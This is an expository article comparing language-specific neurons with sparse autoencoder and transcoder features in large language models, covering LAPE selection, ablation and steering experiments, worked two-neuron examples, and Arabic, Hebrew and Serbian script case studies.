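# Language features from sparse autoencoders compared with language-specific neurons

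## Neurons, features and the ways to test them

Language-specific neurons and language features are two kinds of unit that researchers examine to learn how a large language model internally represents the language it is processing. A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer inside one of the model's own feed-forward blocks. A feature is a direction that a second network, usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), has learned from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output. Some neurons and some features are active mainly on text in one language or script. Researchers have studied them in open models such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, and in Anthropic's Claude.

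Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so switching one off to suppress French may also disrupt Spanish or computer code. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) give this as their reason for turning from neurons to SAE features in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*. Whether features work better has to be tested, and the answer can differ between recognising a language, removing it and producing it.

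### Neurons and superposition

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one vector for each token position. Each layer adds to this vector in two steps, an attention step, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward step:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + FFN(x_mid)

Each step adds its output to the running vector, so the vector is the sum of all earlier outputs. Researchers call this vector the residual stream.

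Gemma and Llama use a gated design in their feed-forward blocks. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, write the activation of neuron i as a_i = σ(g_i)·u_i, where g_i and u_i are dot products of the block's input with two learned weight vectors and σ is a nonlinear function. The block outputs the sum of a_i·w_i over all neurons, where w_i is the fixed direction that neuron i adds to the residual stream. A gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs can correspond to different inputs.

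The nonlinearity acts on each coordinate of the hidden layer separately, which makes concepts somewhat more likely to line up with individual coordinates. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such coordinates a privileged basis in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate it and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's output. The word "neuron" therefore applies only to the feed-forward block.

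Superposition works against the alignment. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles, but the number of almost-orthogonal directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore store more concepts than it has neurons, with some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this with small networks that had to pass five synthetic concepts through two dimensions. When the concepts were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. Sparsity reduces the interference caused by this overlap, since two concepts interfere only when both are present.

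A multilingual model's hidden layer must represent languages alongside topics, grammar, names and code. If these outnumber the neurons, some neurons must serve several of them. Languages seem well suited to sharing neurons because most texts are in one language, so French and Spanish are seldom active on the same token. This is an inference from toy models, and it may not hold equally for every language. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, describes rare concepts as the natural candidates for superposition and suggests that frequent ones may need cleaner directions. If so, English would be more likely than Bulgarian to have a direction to itself.

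A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, however. For superposition, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires that the directions overlap and that a single decoder still recover each value to a stated tolerance. The directions for two concepts can be at right angles to each other but tilted away from the neuron axes. Every neuron then responds to both concepts, even though the concepts do not interfere with each other.

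### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

An SAE is an attempt to find the directions without knowing them in advance. It takes an activation x and computes

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which produces a long list z of feature activations, most of them zero. The second is the decoder, which rebuilds x as a weighted sum of directions, where d_i, the i-th column of W_dec, is the direction of feature i. The dictionary has many more features than the activation has dimensions. The SAEs that Andrylie and colleagues used on Llama 3.2 1B have about 131,000 features per layer, 64 times the width of the vector they reconstruct.

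Without a sparsity constraint the dictionary would be of little use, since many dense combinations can rebuild the same vector. The early recipe, which Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied to small models, minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ z_i

with each direction held at a fixed length. The second term is an L1 penalty. It pushes weak activations to zero, but it also shrinks the strong ones. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest activations on each token (k = 32 in the Llama SAEs just mentioned). JumpReLU gives each feature a learned threshold θ_i: an input below it yields zero, and an input above it passes at full size. Gemma Scope, the open suite of SAEs for Gemma 2, uses JumpReLU.

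Whatever the constraint, an SAE leaves a reconstruction error e = x − x̂. The SAEs that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained on Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% in e. If part of the language signal is in e, the dictionary's features will miss it. A dictionary can also split one concept over several features, in which case removing one "French feature" removes only part of the French signal.

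A transcoder has the same two equations and a different target. As Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, set it out, it takes the input of a feed-forward block and learns to produce the block's output, so the error term becomes ‖FFN(x) − x̂‖². The encoder row of a transcoder feature is thus a direction in the block's input, and its decoder column a direction in the block's output. The cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, goes further. Its features take their input from the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones:

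a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ_{ℓ′ ≤ ℓ} W_dec^{ℓ′→ℓ} a^{ℓ′}

Here ŷ^ℓ is the reconstructed output of the block at layer ℓ. One cross-layer feature can replace a chain of near-copies that separate transcoders would learn at successive layers. The choice of dictionary also affects what an intervention removes. Removing an SAE feature from the residual stream takes out what all earlier layers have written along that direction, whereas removing a transcoder feature only leaves out what the feed-forward blocks would add.

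Templeton and colleagues compared a sample of their SAE features with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of the features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. Shabalin and Piotrowski found closer matches in transcoders. They define a "neuron feature" as a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder both point in nearly the same direction as those of one neuron. In 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features were a minority of the dictionary but accounted for roughly half or more of all feature activations in late layers. The two findings do not contradict each other, because the first concerns a residual-stream SAE at the middle layer and the second concerns transcoders towards the end of the model.

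The second finding complicates comparisons between features and neurons. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature fired about a third as often as its neuron, on a subset of the same contexts. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that neurons score about as well as transcoder features on interpretability when only the strongest activations are counted, but clearly worse when weaker ones are included. Features may therefore seem more interpretable partly because of their thresholds, which a researcher could apply directly to neurons.

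### Interventions and measures

The simplest intervention sets a neuron's activation to zero, or to another fixed value such as its average over a corpus. Zero is not always neutral, because the neuron's usual activation may be nonzero.

Directional ablation works on a direction instead of a coordinate. For a vector d of length 1,

x′ = x − d(d·x)

The dot product d·x measures how much of x lies along d. The formula subtracts that amount, so projection removes everything along d on every token. Cunningham and colleagues instead subtracted only the feature's own contribution, z_i d_i, from the residual stream, which changes nothing on tokens where the feature is inactive. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) applies the same idea to transcoders by setting one feature's activation to zero.

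Steering towards a language means adding something. Andrylie and colleagues use

x′ = x + α z_max d

where z_max is the feature's highest activation in a multilingual corpus and α sets the strength. Templeton and colleagues instead clamp the feature to a chosen value inside the reconstruction and put the error e back unchanged, so that the SAE's imperfections do not leak into the result. They typically needed values outside the feature's observed range to get interesting behaviour. At around 100 times the observed maximum the model typically fell into nonsense, such as repeating one token.

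The experiments repeatedly use four measures. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln p over a text, where p is the probability that the model gave to each actual next token. Perplexity is e raised to that average, so a rise of 0.1 in cross-entropy multiplies perplexity by about 1.105. Both suit experiments that damage the model, because the text stays fixed while the model changes. Language accuracy is the share of outputs that a classifier assigns to the intended language. It suits steering experiments, but a model steered toward French could score 100% by repeating a single French word. BLEU rates a translation by the short word sequences it shares with a human reference, with a penalty for brevity. It falls when the translation is bad and also when a good translation is in the wrong language, so explaining a change in BLEU takes a second measure.

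### A two-neuron example

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and French text produces the activation d = (0.6, 0.8) while Spanish text produces s = (0.8, −0.6). Both vectors have length 1. An activation's French reading is its dot product with d, and its Spanish reading is its dot product with s. Both neurons respond to both languages, so both are polysemantic. But d and s are at right angles, since d·s = 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so there is no superposition in Shi and colleagues' sense.

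An experimenter who wants to remove French would probably choose neuron 2, the more active of the two on French text. Setting it to zero turns French text into (0.6, 0). Its French reading drops to 0.36, and its Spanish reading rises from 0 to 0.48. Spanish text becomes (0.8, 0) and keeps 64% of its Spanish reading. Projecting out d instead takes French text to zero and leaves Spanish text unchanged.

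If d stays the same but the Spanish direction moves to about (0.99, −0.12), the two directions overlap, with a cosine of 0.5. Spanish text then has a French reading of 0.5 before any intervention. Projecting out d still removes French entirely, but it also subtracts half of d from Spanish text, which lowers the Spanish reading to 1 − 0.5² = 0.75.

| Directions | Intervention | French text, French reading | French text, Spanish reading | Spanish text, Spanish reading |
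|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right angle | None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right angle | Neuron 2 set to zero | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Right angle | d projected out | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cosine 0.5 | None | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cosine 0.5 | Neuron 2 set to zero | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Cosine 0.5 | d projected out | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

In the overlapping case, zeroing neuron 2 harms Spanish less than projection does, though it also leaves a third of French in place. The harm is smaller only because of where Spanish happens to lie. If Spanish were on the other side of French, at about (−0.39, 0.92), the cosine would still be 0.5, but zeroing neuron 2 would leave only 15% of Spanish. Projection would do the same damage in both cases because its effect depends only on the angle between the languages, whereas the effect of zeroing a neuron depends on where the languages lie relative to the neuron axes.

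A threshold can keep the French feature from activating on Spanish text. With a JumpReLU threshold of 0.6, the feature has an activation of 1 on French text but is inactive on Spanish text, where its pre-activation is only 0.5. Subtracting the feature's contribution then removes French without affecting Spanish. However, if the Spanish signal is 1.3 times as strong, the pre-activation rises to 0.65, so the feature activates and subtracting its contribution affects Spanish too.

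In the right-angled case, adding the French direction d to Spanish text gives (1.4, 0.2), which has a reading of 1 in both languages. Setting neuron 2 to 0.8, its value on French text, instead gives (0.8, 0.8), with a French reading of 1.12 and a Spanish reading of 0.16. Setting the polysemantic neuron is the better way to switch from Spanish to French here because it carries the two languages with opposite signs.

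Features are therefore claimed to have three advantages over neurons: cleaner detection, narrower damage and stronger control. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. Cleaner detection means that a feature is active on one language and quiet on the rest. Researchers can check this by counting activations or with a score such as LAPE, which is low when a unit fires on few languages. Detection alone is weak evidence that the model relies on the unit. Shi and colleagues recount an experiment in which Gurnee and colleagues switched off a neuron that detects French text, and the loss rose by 8% in a model of 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one of 6.9 billion. Narrower damage means that removing the unit raises perplexity in its own language and has small off-target effects, which are unintended changes in other languages or abilities. Stronger control means that adding the unit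 makes the model write in the intended language more reliably, in text that still makes sense.

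## Language-specific neurons and what switching them off does

Two groups showed that changing a small share of a model's neurons can damage its ability in one language or make it write in that language. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, switched neurons off and measured which languages the model got worse at. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, fixed neurons at chosen values and measured which language the model wrote in. The follow-up studies of 2025 build on these methods, and sparse autoencoder features have to improve on the results from neurons.

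### Selecting neurons with LAPE

LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. To compute it, Tang and colleagues ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through each model. The firing rate p_k is the share of tokens in language k on which the neuron is above zero. In gated blocks they looked only at the gate value σ(g_i), so a neuron counts as firing even when its full activation σ(g_i)·u_i is negative. They then divided the rates by their sum and took the entropy:

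q_k = p_k / Σ_m p_m

LAPE = −Σ_k q_k ln q_k

With three languages, the score ranges from 0, for a neuron that fires on only one, to ln 3 ≈ 1.10, for a neuron that fires equally often on all three.

| Firing rates | After normalisation | LAPE (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.94, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.28 |
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.02 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.03 |

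Normalising hides how often the neuron fires overall. Rates of 0.006, 0.0002 and 0.0002 also give a score of 0.28, although a neuron with those rates almost never fires. So besides selecting the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, Tang and colleagues required a firing rate above a threshold in at least one language. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of all firing rates, which was 0.515 in the largest model. A selected neuron belongs to every language in which its firing rate exceeds the threshold, so it can belong to more than one.

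Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* that the score also depends on which languages the researcher includes. Adding a fourth language on which the first neuron in the table also fires at 0.60 would raise that neuron's score from 0.28 to 0.84. Similarly, a "French" neuron may turn out to be a Romance neuron once Spanish and Italian are included. The same caution applies to features, because Andrylie and colleagues later used LAPE to select them.

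### Switching the selected neurons off

Tang and colleagues worked mainly with LLaMA-2, which Meta trained mostly on English, and BLOOM, an open model trained on a more balanced mix of languages. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the 1% cutoff selected about 23,000 of the 2.29 million neurons. Only 836 of them were specific to English, compared with about 5,000 to 6,200 for each of the other six languages. Most of the selected neurons were in the first few and last few layers.

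The researchers set one language's neurons to zero and measured the change in perplexity on every language. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the large increases were mostly in the language whose neurons had been switched off. BLOOM, OPT, Mistral and Phi-2 showed similar patterns. When the researchers selected neurons using entropy computed from average activations instead of firing rates, switching off the Indonesian neurons also damaged the model's Spanish.

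Chinese and Japanese were the clearest exception. Switching off the neurons of either language raised perplexity in the other, and the two languages shared about 25% of their selected neurons. Tang and colleagues suggest this is because the languages share written characters. French and Spanish were also linked. When the researchers varied the share of selected neurons from 0 to 10% and switched off the French ones, Spanish was the only other language in which the model became noticeably worse.

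The damage looks much broader when the model writes its own text. Tang and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 answer open-ended questions in six languages, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the change from the unmodified model, calculated from their scores.

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
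| Random | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.16 | −0.17 | +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Chinese | −1.84 | −0.63 | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| French | −0.61 | −1.69 | −1.22 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.10 |
| Spanish | −0.79 | −1.62 | −1.50 | −0.56 | −0.82 | −0.30 |
| Vietnamese | −0.37 | −1.00 | −1.02 | −0.96 | −0.57 | −0.12 |
| Indonesian | −0.63 | −1.09 | −0.84 | −0.49 | −1.32 | −0.06 |
| Japanese | −1.09 | −0.50 | −0.44 | −0.21 | −0.79 | −1.02 |

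In three of the six rows, another language's score fell more than the score of the language whose neurons were switched off. Switching off the Japanese neurons lowered the Chinese score slightly more than the Japanese score, and switching off the Vietnamese neurons lowered the French and Spanish scores about as much as the Vietnamese score. The scores come from a single automated judge, and Japanese started at only 2.86, so it had less room to fall. Even so, many of the drops in other languages are several times larger than any drop in the random row. Perplexity on fixed text may understate these side effects, because the model doesn't generate the text itself.

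One example suggests that the Chinese neurons affect script as well as language. When the neurons for Simplified Chinese were switched off, the model answered a Simplified Chinese question in a mixture of Traditional characters, English phrases and half-romanised names.

### Fixing neurons to change the output language

Kojima and colleagues measured how well each neuron works as a classifier for a given language. They took 500 texts in each of six languages and averaged each neuron's output over the tokens of each text. They ranked all 3,000 texts by that average and computed the average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve. For French, the score is 1 if every French text ranks above every other text, and about 0.17 if the ranking is random, since one text in six is French.

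They kept the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest, because a neuron that is reliably low on French also identifies French. During generation they fixed all 2,000 at their median output on texts in the target language. Their definition of a neuron is broader than the one used here, so they count about 1.36 million in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, while Tang and colleagues count 352,000.

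Each model wrote 100 texts per setting, given only the marker that opens a text. The figures below are language accuracy in per cent, averaged over the six target languages.

| Model | Unmodified | Top 1,000 fixed | Bottom 1,000 fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 564M | 9.3 | 80.3 | 38.5 | 88.3 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 12.3 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 92.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.5 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 |

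The lowest-scoring neurons were sometimes better than the highest-scoring ones for steering a model's output language. In BLOOM, fixing the values of the top 1,000 Chinese neurons produced Chinese in 1% of texts, while fixing those of the bottom 1,000 produced it in 89%. A method that looks only for neurons that switch on for a language would miss the bottom group. Llama 2 was far harder to steer, producing Chinese in at most 50% of texts and French in only 7%.

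High accuracy did not guarantee useful text. One Spanish sample from XGLM was a list of South American countries, with several repeated. Kojima and colleagues also asked the models to translate English "into a target language" without naming one. Holding the German neurons at fixed values raised XGLM's German output from 0 to 38%, but BLEU stayed at zero, and the model tended to write the word "Deutsch". Llama 2's German output rose from 0 to 66%, and its BLEU score rose from 2.6 to 17.7. Fixing more than roughly 1,000 to 10,000 neurons made the text deteriorate and eventually collapse.

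When the prompt did name a language, fixing the neurons seldom changed the output language. When the prompt named German, fixing the neurons of any other language changed the output to that language at most 3% of the time. Fixing the German neurons themselves raised accuracy from 96 to 99% but lowered BLEU from 32.8 to 24.4, so it damaged translations that were already in the right language. Chinese and Japanese were again the exception. When the prompt named Japanese, fixing the Chinese neurons produced Chinese 96% of the time.

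### Adding, subtracting and amplifying

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Arithmetics* that overwriting a neuron's value discards information about the context. They instead add the neuron's average activation on target-language text to its current value, and set the source language's neurons to zero. They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with six short questions in 21 languages, trying to force an answer in each of the other languages. Using the 5% of neurons with the lowest LAPE scores, adding and zeroing together succeeded in 55.4% of cases. Adding alone succeeded in 43.3%, and the older method of replacing values succeeded in 42.8%, even with the source neurons zeroed.

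Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German were among the easier languages to force, while languages with less training data were harder. Gurgurov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not closely examine the fluency of the forced answers, so the 55.4% measures only language choice.

They also switched off the neurons of major languages one after another. With its English neurons off, Llama 3.1 answered some English questions in Spanish, French or Russian, and as they switched off more languages, it answered in Arabic, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. Setting the neurons to zero was not enough, so they used −1 in Llama 3.1 and −2.5 in Mistral Nemo, and even then some answers were still in English.

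*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues, 2025) also shows the problem with setting neurons to zero. The researchers amplified LAPE neurons for 18 languages in Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and SeaLLMs, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Their steering score measures how often the intervention raises the log-probability of an answer in the target language relative to the same answer in another language. Raising each neuron's activation to its highest sentence average in a reference corpus gave an average score of about 92%.

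That number counts any shift toward the target language, however small, even if the model never writes a word of it. When Gemma 2 started from Indonesian, setting its English neurons to zero moved the balance toward English in 100% of cases, the same rate as amplifying them. Setting them to a low value (the 10th percentile) did so in only 10%. One possible explanation is that the English neurons are normally below zero on Indonesian text, so "switching them off" raises their values.

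Amplification worked best when the prompt did not name the target language. When a translation prompt did not name French, amplifying the French neurons raised the BLEU score of the 7-billion-parameter SeaLLMs model from 0.3 to 25.0. When the prompt did name French, amplification lowered BLEU from 30.5 to 29.1 in the same model and from 41.9 to 37.7 in Gemma 2 9B. On XWinograd, a test of commonsense reasoning, amplifying the neurons of the language in use changed average accuracy by between −0.8 and +1.3 points across the six models. Amplifying another language's neurons lowered it by between 3.4 and 7.2 points.

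Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, tested Kojima's method in more ordinary conditions, with instruction-tuned models and prompts that named the language. They report that wrong-language answers fell by only 0.83% on average. The individual results they list show an average fall of about 2.5 points, but most of that comes from BLOOMZ on Japanese, where wrong-language answers to general questions fell from 72% to 25%. On Indonesian news summaries, the same model's wrong-language rate rose from 13% to 34%. In the failures they analysed, the intervention usually made target-language tokens more probable, but none became the most probable, so the output did not change.

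Results on other tasks conflict. Mondal and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on English examples, then tried amplifying or fine-tuning the target language's neurons. Neither consistently improved results in that language. Gurgurov and colleagues, who did no fine-tuning, report gains of up to 10–20% on some tasks, but from much lower starting points. Llama 3.1 initially scored 13% on Urdu inference, a task with three possible answers, where guessing would give about 33%. Many of its outputs probably matched none of the three labels, so a gain there could reflect better-formed answers more than better reasoning in Urdu.

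Mondal and colleagues also reported that zeroing LAPE neurons raised perplexity without a matching loss of task performance. Their results on natural language inference support this better than their results on question answering. Llama's inference accuracy in Vietnamese fell only from 80.5 to 79.8%, while exact matches in question answering fell from 38 to 23% in Hindi and from 56 to 33% in Chinese.

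### Groups of neurons and single neurons

These experiments are good evidence that the selected groups have a causal effect. Switching off random neurons had little effect in Tang's test, and intervening on the right group could change the output language in several model families. But the interventions changed whole groups at once, usually hundreds or thousands of neurons, so they cannot show that any one neuron represents a language. A few neurons might account for most of a group's effect, or each might contribute a little.

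The groups for different languages overlap, which is another reason not to interpret their neurons individually. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the counts for the seven languages add up to about 34,500, but there are only about 23,000 distinct neurons, so each selected neuron belongs to 1.5 languages on average. Gurgurov and colleagues found that Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons in Llama 3.1, over two-thirds of each language's set. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes neurons that move a model's internal state between language-specific and shared regions of activation space. Only some of these neurons are specific to one language.

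There is also no single agreed set of neurons for a language. Mondal and colleagues compared LAPE with a rule that uses a high percentile of activation, instead of zero, as its threshold, and the two rules selected largely different neurons. Zeroing the LAPE set for Chinese cut Llama's exact matches from 56% to 33%, while zeroing the other set left them at 55%.

Some of the neurons also affect content. When Xie and colleagues intervened on the Japanese neurons of Llama 3 8B, 84% of answers stayed in the same language, but the content score rose for 19% of answers and fell for 18%. Polysemantic neurons would explain this, and Mondal and colleagues explain their negative results the same way. Neither group tested this explanation by separating the functions of individual neurons.

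The size of these neuron groups complicates any comparison with features. Removing one French feature differs from zeroing 6,000 French neurons in the kind of unit, the number of units, and the total change to the model's activations. If removing the feature damages Spanish less, the reason could be that it changes the activations less. A fair test has to compare the two interventions when they do similar damage to French.

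## Arabic and Hebrew script features in a one-layer model

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder on a very small model, picked out one feature for Arabic script and another for Hebrew, and searched for a single neuron equivalent to each. This was the first detailed comparison of features with neurons for a writing system, and it came a year before the 2024 studies of neuron groups.

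The transformer, trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection, had one attention step and one feed-forward block with 512 neurons. The block used a ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero, so neuron activations were never negative. The autoencoder took the 512 activations as input, so each feature is a weighted combination of the neurons and can be compared with them directly. The main dictionary had 4,096 features, eight for each neuron.

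Bricken and colleagues chose Arabic and Hebrew because each has its own blocks in Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, so a program can recognise the script. They acknowledge picking features that were easy to analyse. The two cases therefore show what a feature can be like, but they may not be typical.

### A score for Arabic script

To check the feature, the researchers needed a way to label tokens as Arabic that did not depend on the autoencoder. They scored a string s by how much more likely it is in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole:

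score(s) = ln [ P(s | Arabic) / P(s) ]

They estimated the numerator with Bayes' rule, P(s | Arabic) = P(Arabic | s)·P(s) / P(Arabic). P(s) then cancels, which leaves

score(s) = ln [ P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic) ]

They set P(Arabic | s) to 1 if every character in the string comes from an Arabic Unicode block, and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise. They estimated P(Arabic) from a random sample of the data. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens, so an all-Arabic string scores about 6.6 and a string containing a Latin letter scores about −16.4.

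The tokenizer often splits an Arabic character into two tokens. For these fragments, the researchers sampled occurrences and counted how often they belonged to Arabic text. Because a feature can also respond to earlier text, they scored several strings ending at each token and kept the highest score. Punctuation that Arabic shares with other scripts counts as non-Arabic even in the middle of an Arabic sentence, so some of the feature's apparent false alarms may not be errors.

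### Specificity and sensitivity

Bricken and colleagues use "specificity" for what statisticians usually call precision, which here is the share of the feature's active tokens that are in Arabic script. That share was 81%, over 600 times Arabic script's share of the training data. It rose from 25% when the feature was barely active to 98% when its activation was above 5. Most of the feature's total activation came from Arabic text, because its activations on other text were mostly weak.

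The feature did less well on sensitivity, which is how often it is active when the text is Arabic. In a set of random examples, it was not active on any of the five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. A different Arabic feature was active on exactly those tokens. When the tokenizer had split a character in two, the main feature was typically active only on the last part, and a third feature was active on the first.

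The feature's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the Arabic score over 40 million tokens, a measure that reflects both specificity and sensitivity. If the feature were simply on or off, this correlation and a precision of 81% would mean that it caught about two-thirds of Arabic tokens. This is only a rough estimate because the activation varies in strength. Whatever the exact share, the dictionary had split Arabic over several features.

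### Effects on the model's output

A feature could match Arabic text closely even if the model doesn't use it, because an autoencoder can pick up patterns that come from the data alone. Bricken and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling the model's weights and training another autoencoder on the shuffled model. Many of its features responded to a single token. When Claude wrote explanations of features and used them to predict activations, the median score was higher for the shuffled model than for the real one. But Claude did no better than chance at predicting which output tokens the shuffled model's features would promote. A feature's effects on the output are therefore better evidence than its activations that the model uses it.

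In a one-layer model these effects are easy to estimate, because little computation separates the feed-forward block from the output. The researchers multiplied the Arabic feature's direction by the remaining weights to see how it changed each token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability. The change was close to zero for most tokens, but much higher for a small, separate group of Arabic characters and the fragments that begin them.

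They then subtracted the feature's contribution from the neuron activations throughout a text. In the examples they show, this made the Arabic tokens less likely, and the only tokens that became more likely were punctuation marks shared with other scripts. These examples show that the feature helps the model predict Arabic, but they do not measure average damage to Arabic or other languages, so they are weak evidence for narrower damage.

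In the opposite test, the researchers gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, and held the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued the text. The model wrote Arabic script instead of continuing the sequence. This is an early demonstration of using a single feature to control a model's output, but the researchers did not report how often the text was in Arabic or how fluent it was. Text in Arabic script could also be Persian, Urdu or nonsense, and a one-layer model writes poorly in any language.

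### The search for a matching neuron

To look for an Arabic neuron, the researchers checked the 20 texts that activated each neuron most strongly. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20, with one text in Arabic, 18 in English and one in Cyrillic. They also examined the feature's direction, in which 27 neurons had weights of at least 0.1 in absolute value. The three largest weights by this measure were all negative, so the feature partly consists of certain neurons being less active than usual.

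Finally, they looked for the neuron whose activation correlated best with the feature's and found neuron 489, which responded to a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic made up only a small part of the text that activated it, and the tokens it promoted most included Russian and Korean ones. The researchers call its similarity to the Arabic feature "quite minimal". They see the mixture as a sensible use of superposition, since languages rarely occur together.

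The Hebrew feature gave similar results, and its best-matching neuron was again neuron 489. The feature raised the logits of Hebrew characters. It was specific to Hebrew when strongly active, but weakly active on some other non-Latin scripts. Its correlation with the Hebrew score was lower, perhaps because a second feature handled the token that begins most Hebrew characters.

| | Arabic feature | Hebrew feature |
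|---|---|---|
| Correlation with script score | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Closest neuron | 489 | 489 |
| Correlation with that neuron | "quite minimal" | 0.1 |
| Neurons with the script in their top examples | 1 | 0 |
| Correlation with the matching feature in a second model | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The last row comes from a second transformer trained on the same data with a different random initialization. Both features reappeared there, so they were not specific to one training run. Across the dictionary, the median correlation between a feature and its best match in the second model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

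This is good evidence that no single neuron in the model detects Arabic or Hebrew as cleanly as a feature does, but it does not rule out that a group of neurons could. The feature is a weighted sum of neurons, so the right group with the right weights would match its direction exactly. LAPE and Kojima's method both select groups of neurons, but unlike an autoencoder, neither learns a separate weight for each one.

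### Later support

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher outside Anthropic, trained an autoencoder on a different one-layer model and described the results in a comment published with Bricken and colleagues' paper. About 4% of his features were each explained well by a single neuron, and another 4% by a group of two to ten neurons. The other 92% were spread over many neurons. Templeton and colleagues' comparison in Claude 3 Sonnet is consistent with this result, though the neuron-like transcoder features of Shabalin and Piotrowski are an exception.

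Arabic-script features also appear in larger open models. Neuronpedia, an online directory of features, lists one in layer 35 of Gemma 2 9B with the label "Arabic characters or elements related to Arabic script", and a similar one for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o-mini wrote both labels. These entries suggest that such features are common, but an automatic label does not show that a feature responds only to Arabic script.

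### Script or language

Bricken and colleagues describe their feature as one for Arabic script, and it is also active on Persian and Urdu. Their score depends only on which characters a text contains, so it could not have separated these languages from Arabic. Any test that uses one language per script also fails to separate language from script. If a feature is active on Greek and inactive on English, Russian and Chinese, it could represent the Greek language or the Greek alphabet.

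One solution is to keep the language the same and change the script. Serbian suits this because its speakers use both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one into the other without changing a word. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, took 300 sentences in four forms: English, Serbian in Latin letters, Serbian in Cyrillic, and Russian. Each form had the original sentence, a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, giving 3,600 texts. In this factorial design, comparing two texts that differ in only one property isolates the effect of that property.

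Karne ran the texts through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which SAE features were active at the final token in each layer. Karne measured the similarity between two texts with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features active on both texts divided by the number active on at least one. In one middle layer, a text activated about 22 features on average. The last column below shows how many features two texts would share at each index if both activated exactly 22.

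| What differs | Texts compared | Mean Jaccard index | Shared features out of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin | 0.73 | 19 |
| Wording | English and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 17 |
| Language | Serbian Cyrillic and Russian | 0.50 | 15 |
| Script, language and wording | English and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 12 |
| Everything, including meaning | English and unrelated Russian | 0.13 | 5 |

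Changing only the script replaced about three of the 22 features, fewer than rewording a sentence in the same script did. Cyrillic text needed about 15% more tokens, but differences in token count explained only 3% of the variation in overlap. The language comparison is less controlled because translating a sentence also changes its words. The results had the same order in Llama 3.1 8B, but the index for script alone was only 0.48, so the size of the effect depends on the model and its dictionary.

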